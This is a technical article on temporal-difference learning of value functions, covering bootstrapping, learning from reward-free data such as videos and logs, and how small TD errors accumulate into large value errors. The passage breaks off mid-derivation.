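# Value functions learned by temporal-difference methods from unlabelled data, and how they hold up when a policy is optimised against them

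## What is a value function, and how is it learned by bootstrapping?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, a value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation onward. For example, a chess program's value function might assign each position a predicted chance of winning, and a robot controller's might assign each pair of posture and motor command a predicted total of future reward. These estimates let a program choose between actions whose consequences arrive much later.

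Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a widely used way to train a value function. It moves each estimate towards a later estimate by the same learner, so it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, and nobody has to label each situation as good or bad. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the method its name and its first formal theory. He saw it as an advantage of learning to predict that the training examples come directly from the ordinary stream of observations, without a teacher. A drawback of TD learning is that an error in one estimate can enter the training of another.

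### States, returns and values

At each step the learner, or agent, is in a state s, a description of the present situation that ideally contains everything relevant to what happens next. The agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a number, the reward r, and a new state s′. The agent's rule for acting is its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step.

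The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from a point onward. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% as much as the next one if γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much if γ = 0.99. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

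Value functions come in two forms. V(s) estimates the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. Q(s, a) estimates the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. An agent with Q can compare actions directly, while an agent with only V also needs to know where each action leads. Both depend on the policy: the same chess position is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner. The true values are the expectations themselves,

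V^π(s) = E_π[G | s] and Q^π(s, a) = E_π[G | s, a],

and the value error is the gap between an estimate and the true value. Outside small problems nobody can compute the true values exactly, so the value error usually stays unknown.

Since the return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the true values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = E_π[r + γV^π(s′)].

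TD learning turns this equation into a training rule.

### Learning from outcomes and from estimates

The Monte Carlo method waits until the end of an episode, such as one game or one trip through a maze. It then moves the estimate for each state the agent visited towards the return that actually followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)].

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The simplest TD method, TD(0), makes its update one step later, without waiting for the end:

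V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The quantity r + γV(s′) is the TD target, and the whole bracket is the TD error. The method bootstraps because the target contains another of the learner's own estimates, V(s′). The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* points out that the TD target is an estimate both because it uses one sampled next step in place of the average over all possible next steps and because it uses the current V in place of the true value.

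A chain of three states shows the difference. The agent always moves from A to B to C and then stops. The first two moves give no reward, and the move out of C gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. All estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5.

| Episodes completed | Monte Carlo: A, B, C | TD(0): A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.05, 4.50, 5.00 | 0, 0, 5.00 |
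| 2 | 6.08, 6.75, 7.50 | 0, 2.25, 7.50 |
| 3 | 7.09, 7.88, 8.75 | 1.01, 4.50, 8.75 |

In the first episode, the Monte Carlo return from A is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and the estimate for A moves halfway there. TD(0) changes only the estimate for C, because the estimates for B and C were still 0 when the agent left A and B. In the second episode, the estimate for C is 5, so the target for B is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the estimate for B rises to 2.25. The reward of 10 is the only part of any target that comes from the world and not from the learner, and under TD(0) it reaches A through the estimates for C and B. The horizon is the number of decisions that value information must cross in this way, and errors can build up along it.

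Monte Carlo looks better here only because the chain has no randomness. Suppose instead that leaving C gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, which leaves the true values unchanged, and that the estimates are already correct. If the reward is 20, the Monte Carlo target for A is 16.2 and its estimate jumps from 8.1 to 12.15; if the reward is 0, the estimate falls to 4.05. The TD target for A is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in both cases, so its estimate stays at 8.1. But if the estimate for B is wrongly 15, the TD target for A becomes 13.5, and A's estimate moves up to 10.8 whatever the reward. Monte Carlo targets are correct on average but have high variance, meaning that they scatter widely. TD targets scatter less, but any error in the next state's estimate biases them.

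Sutton used a board game to argue for accepting the bias. A player knows from experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player then reaches it from a position they have never seen before, and happens to win. A method that learns from outcomes would rate the new position as winning, while a TD method would rate it about as bad as the position it led to. The TD estimate is better because the later luck had nothing to do with the new position. Sutton also noted that this reasoning fails if the bad position always wins when reached from the new one. In that case, the description of the bad position omits relevant history, and the TD estimate can be worse than the outcome.

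If the estimates do not change during an episode, the Monte Carlo error at a state equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state to the end of the episode. *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a drive home from work in which the driver predicts the total journey time at each stage. The driver predicts 30 minutes on leaving the office, then 40 because of rain, 35 after a quick stretch of highway, 40 behind a slow truck, and 43 on entering the home street. The drive takes 43 minutes, so the first prediction was 13 minutes short, which equals the sum of the successive changes of +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. A TD learner can compute each change as it happens, but the 13-minute error is not known until the driver gets home.

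### Between the two

Nothing forces a choice between one step and the whole episode. An n-step target takes n observed rewards and then the estimate of the state reached:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ).

The n-step target is the TD(0) target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo target when n is the length of the episode. If the data come from the policy being evaluated, the largest error in the expected n-step target over all states is at most γⁿ times the largest error in the value estimates it uses. A larger n therefore reduces the bias but includes more random rewards in the target.

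Sutton's TD(λ) family of methods takes a weighted average of all the n-step targets. The one-step target gets weight 1 − λ, the two-step target (1 − λ)λ, the three-step target (1 − λ)λ², and so on, and the full return gets the remaining weight. In the deterministic chain after one episode of TD(0), the one-, two- and three-step targets for A are 0, 4.05 and 8.1, and the three-step target is the full return. With λ = 0.5 their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the averaged target is about 3.04.

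Instead of storing all these targets, an implementation can keep a fading record of recently visited states, called the eligibility trace, and apply each new TD error to those states in proportion to their remaining trace. At λ = 0, it updates only the latest state's value. At λ = 1, in the undiscounted setting Sutton studied, the method makes the same total change over an episode as ordinary supervised learning on the final outcome. Sutton proved this for linear predictions.

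Sutton tested TD(λ) on a random walk, which starts in the middle of a row of five states, steps left or right with equal chance and stops when it leaves the row. The task was to predict the probability of leaving on the right. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the estimates settled, the error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. With a single pass through each set, the error was lowest at a λ of about 0.3 and again highest at λ = 1.

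The first of these results is surprising because the λ = 1 rule fits the outcomes in the training set most closely. Sutton explained that a close fit to past walks does not guarantee good predictions of future ones. He proved that linear TD(0), under repeated presentation, converges to the values that would be exactly right if the transition frequencies in the data were the true ones. The single-pass result arises because TD(0) is slow, moving information back only one state per episode, as in the chain above.

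The same paper contains a convergence proof for TD(0), the first for any TD method, although Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the idea in 1959. The proof assumes linear predictions, linearly independent descriptions of the states, episodes that always end and a small enough step size. Under those conditions, the predictions approach the true values on average. Both the proof and the random walk involve predicting a process that stays fixed during learning. Most uses of value functions break that assumption because the agent acts on what it has learned.

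### Learning to choose actions

To choose actions, the learner applies the same update to Q. The question is which next action should appear in the target. One method, Sarsa, uses the action a′ that the policy actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes it:

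Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose the next state offers two actions with estimates of 10 and 4, the reward is 0 and γ is 0.9. If the policy picks each action half the time, the Sarsa target is 9 on some steps and 3.6 on others, with a mean of 6.3. The Q-learning target is always 9. Sarsa estimates the value of the policy, including its mistakes, while Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on. Because Q-learning uses the highest estimate, its targets tend to be too high when the estimates are noisy.

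This difference changes how an agent behaves in a standard exercise where it must cross a grid beside a cliff. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and it takes a random action one time in ten to explore. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so its agent sometimes falls off while exploring. Sarsa's values include the effect of those accidents, so its agent takes a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

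Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns about the policy that produces the data, called the behaviour policy. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the values of a different policy. This works because Q(s, a) is the return expected after taking action a in state s, whatever the reason a was taken. A learner can therefore train on its own old experience, on another program's logs or on records of people at work. An n-step target that covers several steps also includes rewards from the behaviour policy's later actions, so it needs a correction before it can be used to learn the values of another policy.

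When Q is a table with one entry per state and action, Q-learning converges to the optimal values if every entry keeps receiving updates and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The behaviour policy determines which entries are updated.

### Actor, critic and target network

Many systems learn the policy and the value function as two separate functions, called the actor and the critic. In a simple version, the actor takes an action, the critic computes the TD error, and the actor makes that action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the system can't compare Q for every possible action to find the maximum. The actor can instead shift its action in the direction that increases the critic's Q.

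Large problems also need a neural network in place of a table, so an update to one state changes the estimates for others. If V(s) goes up, V(s′) may go up too, which moves the target as the learner approaches it. A common remedy is a target network, an older copy of the value network that supplies the estimate in the TD target and is updated only occasionally or gradually. Google DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned 49 Atari video games from screen images with a single design, used a target network and drew its training examples at random from a store of past experience. A target network slows the feedback between estimates and targets, but the targets still contain the learner's own estimates.

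### Optimising behaviour against an evaluator

A value function is one kind of evaluator, meaning any learned function whose score chooses or trains behaviour. Another kind is a reward model, which scores a piece of behaviour directly, often after training on human judgements. There are several ways to seek out what an evaluator scores highly:

- Picking the best action. The agent scores every available action and takes the top one. The pressure grows with the number of actions.
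- Picking the best of N samples. A policy proposes N candidates, such as N answers to a question, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Here N measures the pressure.
- Following the gradient. A program changes an action or another input step by step in whichever direction raises the score, and it can arrive at inputs that no policy would have proposed.
- Searching a tree. A game program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions at the end of each line and carries the best results back to the present move. Depth and the number of positions set the pressure.
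- Training a policy. An actor adjusts its parameters over many updates until its ordinary behaviour scores highly, and the selection then persists after training ends.

These methods are often combined. A game program may train a policy against its value function and then search with both. Q-learning also optimises against the value function during training, because computing its target involves choosing the highest-scoring action.

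All five change which situations the evaluator has to score. Its training data came from some behaviour policy, and the average error over those data reveals little about its error on a state or action that the policy almost never produced. A search may still select such a case if its score is high. A learned value function's accuracy on its data therefore needs to be assessed separately from its accuracy on what optimisation selects.

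## What can be learned from data that carries no rewards?

Without rewards, the TD target is γV(s′), so a value function can have zero TD error without containing any information about how good a state is. With γ = 1, zero TD error requires V(s) = V(s′), which every constant function satisfies. A chess program that rated every position 0.5 would have zero TD error on every move.

With γ below 1, the only bounded solution is V = 0 in every state. Let M be the largest absolute value of V. Each V(s) equals γ times an average of later values, so its absolute value is at most γM. Therefore M ≤ γM, which requires M = 0. If all estimates start at 0.5 and γ is 0.99, a hundred full rounds of updates reduce them to about 0.18, and further rounds bring them closer to zero.

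Unlabelled data record which states follow which, but they contain nothing that marks some states as better than others. Bootstrapping cannot add this information, because it only passes value estimates from one state to the next. At least some of the training targets must therefore include a signal from outside the data.

### Results from the rules of a game

In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and the rules determine the winner, without anyone scoring the positions along the way. Programs can generate as many such results as their computing power allows. With a reward of 1 for a win, a constant value of 0.5 no longer matches every target, because the target on the last move of a won game is 1.

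The resulting value function estimates the outcome of a position if the players who produced the games play on from there. Those games contain no direct evidence about opponents with a different style, or about positions that self-play never reached. Most activities outside games also have no rule for deciding a winner.

### Later states as goals

In a log of ordinary behaviour, later states were reachable from earlier ones. Goal relabelling uses this to create rewards. The learner picks a later state g in the log as the goal and assigns a reward of −1 for each step until g is reached. With γ = 1, the value V(s, g) is minus the number of steps from s to g.

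Suppose a robot's logs contain two trips through a building, A → B → C → D and E → C → F. With D as the goal, the values of C, B and A are −1, −2 and −3. With F as the goal, the second trip gives V(C, F) = −1. The first trip never visits F, but its step from B to C can still serve as training data for that goal:

V(B, F) = −1 + V(C, F) = −2, and then V(A, F) = −1 + V(B, F) = −3.

The robot now has an estimate for the trip from A to F, which it never made. Monte Carlo targets can't provide this estimate, because no single log covers the whole trip. Researchers use the term "stitching" for combining partial trips in this way, and it is a main reason to use TD learning on old logs.

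The estimated travel time depends on which policy the learner evaluates. If half the trips from A to C take two steps and half take three, the value under the behaviour policy is −2.5, while a method that prefers the best recorded continuation gives −2. Discounting also makes long distances hard to tell apart. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of −2.71, a goal fifty steps away −9.95, and a goal the robot can never reach −10.

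If training takes goals only from later in the same log, no example shows a goal that is out of reach, so some methods also pair transitions with goals from elsewhere in the data. In either case, the value function measures only travel time, not whether the goal is worth reaching. A route through a crowd gets the same value as a route through an empty corridor that takes just as long. The next section covers experiments that trained goal-reaching values on a billion transitions.

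### Zero as the label for everything else

Often a small part of the data has reward labels. A common approach is to fit a reward model to the labelled part and use it to estimate rewards for the rest, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a cruder method in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They gave every unlabelled transition the task's lowest possible reward, rescaled to zero, and mixed these transitions with the labelled ones. They then ran offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset without further trials.

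Many of the zeros assigned to unlabelled transitions are wrong. If a fraction f of the copies of a transition have the true reward r and the rest have 0, the average reward in the data is fr, which is too low by (1 − f)r. When a random tenth of all the data is labelled, f is about the same everywhere, so all rewards shrink by the same factor and the ranking of policies does not change. When f varies, the ranking can change. For example, an action with a true reward of 1 and labels on 10% of its copies appears to earn 0.1, while one with a true reward of 0.6 and labels on half its copies appears to earn 0.3.

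The extra data can still be worth this bias because they reduce sampling error, which comes from having few examples of each situation. In the performance bound that Yu and colleagues proved, the bias term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and the sampling error term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bias term by 10 and the sampling error term by 100, so extra data help most on long tasks.

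In one test, Yu and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with 10,000 labelled transitions from an expert. Training on these alone gave a score of 17.2. Adding the unlabelled data with zero rewards raised it to 82.7, close to the 83.1 obtained with the true rewards. Using a learned reward model instead gave a score of 0. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model generalised poorly from so few labels. They also noted that zero labels can only underestimate rewards, while a reward model can also overestimate them, and policy training favours actions whose reward is overestimated.

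The results were more mixed for a simulated one-legged robot. Scores are on a scale where an expert policy gets about 100. The labelled sets held 10,000 transitions and the unlabelled sets held a million. In the column for selected data, the learner kept only the unlabelled transitions it assigned a high value.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Zero labels, selected data | True rewards throughout |
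|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero-reward labels hurt most when the labelled data was of medium quality and the unlabelled data was random. True rewards would have raised the score there, so the labels caused the fall. In the second row, the score fell just as far with true rewards, which suggests that the mixture of data was the cause. Much of the large gain in the last row probably comes from imitation, because the offline method keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour, most of which came from an expert.

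A value function trained this way estimates the return in the labelled task, scaled down wherever labels are rare, so it does not distinguish a poor action from a good one that nobody labelled.

### Values from video

Videos of people at work usually have no action labels or rewards. Q(s, a) cannot be learned without actions, but V(s, g) can be learned from pairs of successive frames alone.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, applied goal relabelling to Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday tasks. Their method, VIP, cuts out a random clip, treats its last frame as the goal and assigns a reward of −1 per frame until then. A network turns each image o into a list of numbers φ(o), called an embedding, and the value is the negative distance between two embeddings:

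V(o, g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

One part of the training objective pulls the first and last frames of a clip together. The other part penalises one-step TD errors at the frames between them, which spreads these frames out by their distance in time from the goal. Ma and colleagues started with the problem of learning a policy for the people in the videos, which would require knowing their actions. They converted it into an equivalent problem over value functions, which doesn't require the actions. The conversion assumes that transitions are deterministic, and the method as a whole assumes that the videos show people pursuing goals.

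To use VIP on a robot, the operator supplies a picture of the desired end state. The reward for each step is how much it reduces the distance to that picture. Ma and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each from three camera positions, with a planner that tried out sequences of actions in the simulator and favoured those with high rewards. As the planner compared more sequences, the success rate rose from about 30% to 44%. With other pretrained image representations, success often fell as the planner compared more sequences. This is over-optimisation, in which selecting harder for a high score worsens the true outcome. They did not see it with VIP over the range they tested.

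They also gave a real robot about 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks. When VIP's reward determined which recorded steps to imitate most strongly, the robot folded a towel in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 when it imitated all steps equally. When they trained VIP on those demonstrations alone, without the human videos, the robot failed at every task.

VIP measures how many frames would separate an image from a goal image in a typical human video. A broader question is what else happens on the way to a goal, and Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, built a value function for it. Their V(s, s₊, z) estimates how much an agent that starts in s and pursues intention z will encounter outcome s₊, with later encounters discounted. For example, it could estimate how likely a wet floor is if someone sets out to fill a bucket.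 Because it covers every outcome, it yields a value for any reward function r:

V_r(s, z) = Σ r(s₊) V(s, s₊, z), summed over all outcomes s₊.

The method trains with TD updates on pairs of frames. It draws from the data a transition from s to s′, an outcome, and an intention to reach some recorded state. It then checks whether the move to s′ raised the estimated value of pursuing that intention. If so, the TD update gets a high weight, because the move resembles one that a person with this intention would make. Otherwise the update gets a low weight. In the reported experiments, downstream learners started from the resulting state representations, including one pretrained on YouTube videos of Atari games.

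This check confuses luck with skill. Suppose a person throws a ball at a basket and one throw in ten goes in. Let a hit have the value 1 and a miss 0, ignore discounting, and let favourable transitions have a weight of 0.9 and others 0.1. The estimate V before the throw settles where the two pulls balance:

0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − V) = 0.9 × 0.1 × V,

which gives V = 0.5, five times the true chance. With recorded actions, a learner could average over all throws of the same kind. Without them, a lucky throw looks like a better decision. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this optimism in random environments but did not find it a major nuisance in their experiments.

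### When "later" passes for "better"

When labels come from the order of frames, later frames always count as closer to the goal. Suppose a video shows a person dropping a cup, picking it up and putting it on a shelf. The frame with the cup on the floor comes after the first frame with the cup in hand, so relabelling puts it nearer to the goal. The label correctly counts the frames left in this video, but it wrongly implies that dropping the cup was progress, although it caused a delay. Videos in which a held cup goes quickly onto the shelf can correct the error, but collections of successful demonstrations contain few mishaps to compare with them.

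*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Annotators had marked when each part of a task was achieved and when it was lost again. No evaluator detected the losses reliably. The best F1 score, which combines the share of losses found with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.37. By the same measure, several evaluators scored above 0.9 on gains. In one video, a robot knocks over the shelf it has been putting books on. Five of nine evaluators lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before the fall.

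A common test measures how closely an evaluator's scores follow elapsed time in successful videos. It would not reveal this problem, because an evaluator that tracked only time would pass perfectly. Liang and colleagues found that most of the 27 evaluators they tested follow time when it diverges from the state of the task. Their benchmark is only indirect evidence about VIP and the method of Ghosh and colleagues, because it included neither and many of the evaluators tested do not use TD learning. Also, a true value function need not fall much after a loss of progress if recovery is easy.

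Estimating progress from single images causes a related error when a task repeats the same step. If a task consists of pressing a button eight times, the frames after the second and sixth presses look almost the same. *ProgressCompass* (2026) reports that progress models give such repeated steps nearly identical scores, or mistake an early step for a later one. Telling five models which step was shown cut their error by about four fifths.

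Later methods try to include setbacks in training. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns the signed distance in time between two frames, so a move back towards an earlier state earns a negative reward. Policies trained with this reward had the highest final success rate on 9 of 10 tasks. World Value Models, one of the methods in the survey by Liang and colleagues, trains on clips with repeated or reversed frames, so its labels can stay flat or decrease. But reversed video is an imperfect substitute for real mishaps, such as someone dropping a cup, because those happen forwards in time.

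Other methods use judgements of success. *ViVa* (2026) builds a value model from a video generator and adds a success or failure label for each episode. *Robometer* (2026) learns partly from comparisons between better and worse runs, and in its published examples the score drops sharply after spills and dropped objects. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, Robometer detected more than half of the cases in which a robot undid something it had achieved, but only 26% of all losses of progress.

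### Features first, reward afterwards

A learner can also begin by learning to predict what its policies will encounter, and receive a reward function later. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) calls this zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trained on reward-free transitions should produce a good policy for a new reward without further planning or learning.

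The usual tool is a set of successor features. Let ψ(s) be a list of numbers that describe a state. The successor features of a policy are the discounted sums of these numbers over the states that follow:

F^π(s, a) = E_π[ψ(s₁) + γψ(s₂) + γ²ψ(s₃) + …].

Suppose ψ has two entries, one for being at a charging station and one for being on a wet floor, and a policy's successor features are (4, 1.5). If the reward is 1 for the charger and −2 for the wet floor, then Q = 4 − 3 = 1. If the penalty rises to −3, Q becomes −0.5, and no retraining is necessary. Each entry of F obeys a Bellman equation in which the feature takes the place of the reward, so TD learning can estimate it from old data:

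F^π(s, a) = E_π[ψ(s′) + γF^π(s′, a′)].

In this example a person chose the features. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, learn them along with everything else. Their system has an encoder φ that describes the present state, an encoder ψ that describes future states, a family of policies π_z, and a predictor T that estimates the successor features of each policy. For a recorded transition from s to s′ after action a, it minimises

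‖T(φ(s), a, z) − ψ(s′) − γT(φ(s′), a′, z)‖²,

where a′ is the action that π_z would take in s′. The last two terms form the target, and the update does not adjust them directly. A second loss of the same form exchanges the roles of φ and ψ. Meanwhile each policy π_z learns to choose the action that maximises T(φ(s), a, z)·z. When a reward function arrives, linear regression on some states with known rewards finds the weights w for which ψ(s)·w fits them best, and the agent runs the policy π_w.

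The trivial solution from the start of this section is possible here too, because the loss is zero if both encoders map every state to zero and the predictor outputs zero. Bagatella and colleagues proved that an idealised version with linear predictors avoids this collapse if the predictor reaches its optimum before each small change to the encoders, and if the encoders start with features that vary enough across states. Under the first condition, training preserves the encoders' covariance, which measures how the features vary and overlap, so encoders that start out informative cannot shrink to zero. The practical system does not meet the first condition exactly. It adds a penalty that pushes the features of different states apart, and it uses target networks.

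Further theorems connect the loss to accurate values for any reward. The simplest versions require that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. Irreversible events, such as dropping a glass, violate this condition, and Bagatella and colleagues list the need for symmetry as an open problem.

The TD-JEPA paper compares its method with seven others on 65 tasks of locomotion, navigation and manipulation, using either camera images or direct readings of the robot's state. On the four locomotion and navigation domains, where the maximum score is 1,000, TD-JEPA averaged 629 from images, against 582 for the next best method, and 661 from direct readings, against 648. On nine further datasets it roughly matched the best methods, with average success rates of 41% from images and 38% from direct readings, against 42% and 39%. Some individual gaps were large. From direct readings,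 it succeeded in 34% of attempts to move a single cube, compared with 79% for a method that predicts only the behaviour policy's future.

That rival did well on the nine datasets, whose recorded behaviour is closer to an expert's. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) also models the future under the behaviour policy, which avoids learning the futures of many policies at once. TD-JEPA's policies use the predictor's output to choose actions, and may choose actions that the data does not cover. On these nine datasets, which have low coverage, Bagatella and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the policies close to the recorded actions.

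TD-JEPA predicts how much of each learned feature a policy will encounter. It approximates a new reward by regression on those features, so the fit is limited by what they represent. If the encoders do not separate a full glass from an empty one, no reward function added later can make the policies treat the two differently.

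## How can a value function be wrong when its training error is small?

A TD target includes the learner's own estimate of the next state's value, so a learner can match its targets almost perfectly and still be wrong. If the reward is a thousand steps away, a small mismatch at every step can add up to a large value error at the start.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy always moves through the same states s₀, s₁, …, s_H, and the learner knows the value of the last state exactly. There is no discounting. Let Qₜ be the estimate at step t, rₜ the reward for that step and Q^πₜ the true value. If a positive TD error means an estimate above its target, then

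eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁,

and the value error is εₜ = Qₜ − Q^πₜ. The true values satisfy Q^πₜ = rₜ + Q^πₜ₊₁, so the rewards drop out when we write each estimate as the true value plus its error. This leaves eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁, or εₜ = eₜ + εₜ₊₁. Repeating the step until the end of the chain, where the value error is zero, gives

εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₂ + …, up to the last step.

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) starts from this identity. It is the same sum as in the example of the drive home from work, and it holds for any set of estimates at any point in training.

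The size of the sum depends on how the TD errors relate to each other. Suppose H = 1000 and the mean squared TD error L is 0.01, so a typical TD error is 0.1:

- If the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add. The typical error at the start is √(HL) = √10, or about 3.2.
- If every error is +0.1, the error at the start is 100.
- If the errors alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, they cancel and the estimate at the start is exact.

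The training loss is 0.01 in all three cases. The total error grows as √H when the individual errors are random and as H when they share a constant bias, where H is the length of the task. Making the task four times as long therefore doubles the total error if the errors are random and quadruples it if they share a constant bias.

Xu and colleagues model the random case and give an example of the constant one. If all rewards are negative and something in training shrinks the estimates towards zero, every estimate ends up slightly above its target. They also note that errors accumulate only if they persist. A table with one entry per state and action can reach a TD error of zero everywhere, and then all its values are right. Neural networks usually keep some TD error because they have limited capacity, training stops early and the target network lags behind.

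Discounting limits the sum of TD errors because it multiplies an error k steps ahead by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, random errors of 0.1 level off at a total of about 0.7, and constant errors of 0.1 level off at 10. But a reward 1,000 steps away is also multiplied by about 0.00004, so discounting removes most of the information about a distant goal along with the error.

### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this accumulation happens in a real learner. Its "combination lock" task is a row of H states with two actions in each. One moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end, so it has to learn the right action in all H states.

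They trained two versions of the deep Q-network on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, one with one-step targets and one with 64-step targets. The data covered every state and action evenly, and the longer segments followed the correct actions, so both versions had the same true values to learn. Their TD errors were similar, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew. Within an episode, its value errors increased with distance from the end, as the identity implies. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

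The lock is hardest in the first state, where the errors are largest. The correct action there is worth −H and the wrong one −(H + 1). With 4,096 states, the learner has to distinguish −4,096 from −4,097 using estimates that depend on thousands of later ones. Equal errors in the two estimates don't change which action looks better, but if the errors differ by more than 1, the learner can choose the wrong action.

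### Why the TD error is a poor guide

In the lock, the environment is deterministic and the data cover everything. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied the general case, where outcomes may be random and data may be missing. They use the Bellman error, which is the average TD error for a given state and action. They proved that

value error at (s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy would visit after (s, a),

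where the average starts with (s, a) itself and gives later visits less weight. This is the discounted counterpart of the sum along the chain.

The errors in this average have a sign, which a training loss discards by squaring them. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a value function is too high by exactly 1 everywhere. Each target is then too high by 0.99, so the Bellman error is only 0.01. A second value function is too high or too low by 1 at random, and its average absolute Bellman error is about 1. Both are equally far from the true values, but the first has a Bellman error about a hundred times smaller. When γ is 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

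Missing data cause a worse problem. The formula averages over the states the policy would visit, some of which may not be in the dataset. Suppose the only recorded transition leads from s₀ to s₁ with a reward of 0, and all true values are 0. If the estimates are 99 for s₀ and 100 for s₁, and the discount factor is 0.99, the target for s₀ is 0.99 × 100 = 99 and the TD error is zero. Any other pair of estimates in the same ratio would fit equally well. The reward label is correct, so missing data alone can cause the error.

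Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect on five simulated robots by comparing two ways of evaluating a trained policy. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) adjusts both the estimate and the next estimate inside its target to minimise the difference between estimate and target. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) adjusts only the estimate and takes the next estimate from a target network. The datasets came from the policy itself or from noisy versions of it. The table gives the results for the humanoid robot, with value errors as a fraction of the average true value.

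| Noise in the data | BRM: squared Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With the noisiest data, BRM's squared Bellman error was several thousand times smaller than FQE's, but its value error was six times larger. BRM can reduce its loss by changing the estimates for actions that the policy would take but the data do not contain, and nothing in the data corrects those estimates. FQE was more accurate on every noisy dataset for all five robots. Its accuracy still depends on the network estimating the values of the missing actions well, and its training loss was no better a measure of accuracy than BRM's.

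Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error among value functions trained by the same algorithm, when the data came from the policy under evaluation. So the TD error can help to track one method on fresh data. But it can't reliably rank different methods, and on old logs it can fall close to zero while the values remain very inaccurate.

### How a local error spreads

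Even with data from the right policy, bootstrapping can carry an error from one part of the state space to another. Neural networks also tend to give similar values to similar inputs, even where the true values differ sharply. For example, two points on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but only one may have a short path to a reward.

In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018), Penedones, Vincent and colleagues trained value networks on maps with such walls, using 100 random walks of up to 2,000 steps. One map had two separate rooms, with a reward only in the lower one. With Monte Carlo targets, the errors stayed close to the wall. With TD targets, they spread deep into the upper room, where every true value is zero, and the values in the lower room appeared too low. Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation. The networks evaluated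 a fixed policy on that policy's own data, so neither old logs nor a search for the best action contributed to the errors.

They also worked out a simple case exactly. A walker moves along the states 0, 1, 2, and so on. From any state above 0 it steps away from 0 with probability p, which is below one half, and back towards 0 with probability q = 1 − p. There are no rewards, so every true value is zero. Now suppose that the network's smoothing holds the estimate at state 0 at α, while the other estimates are free. TD learning then settles at

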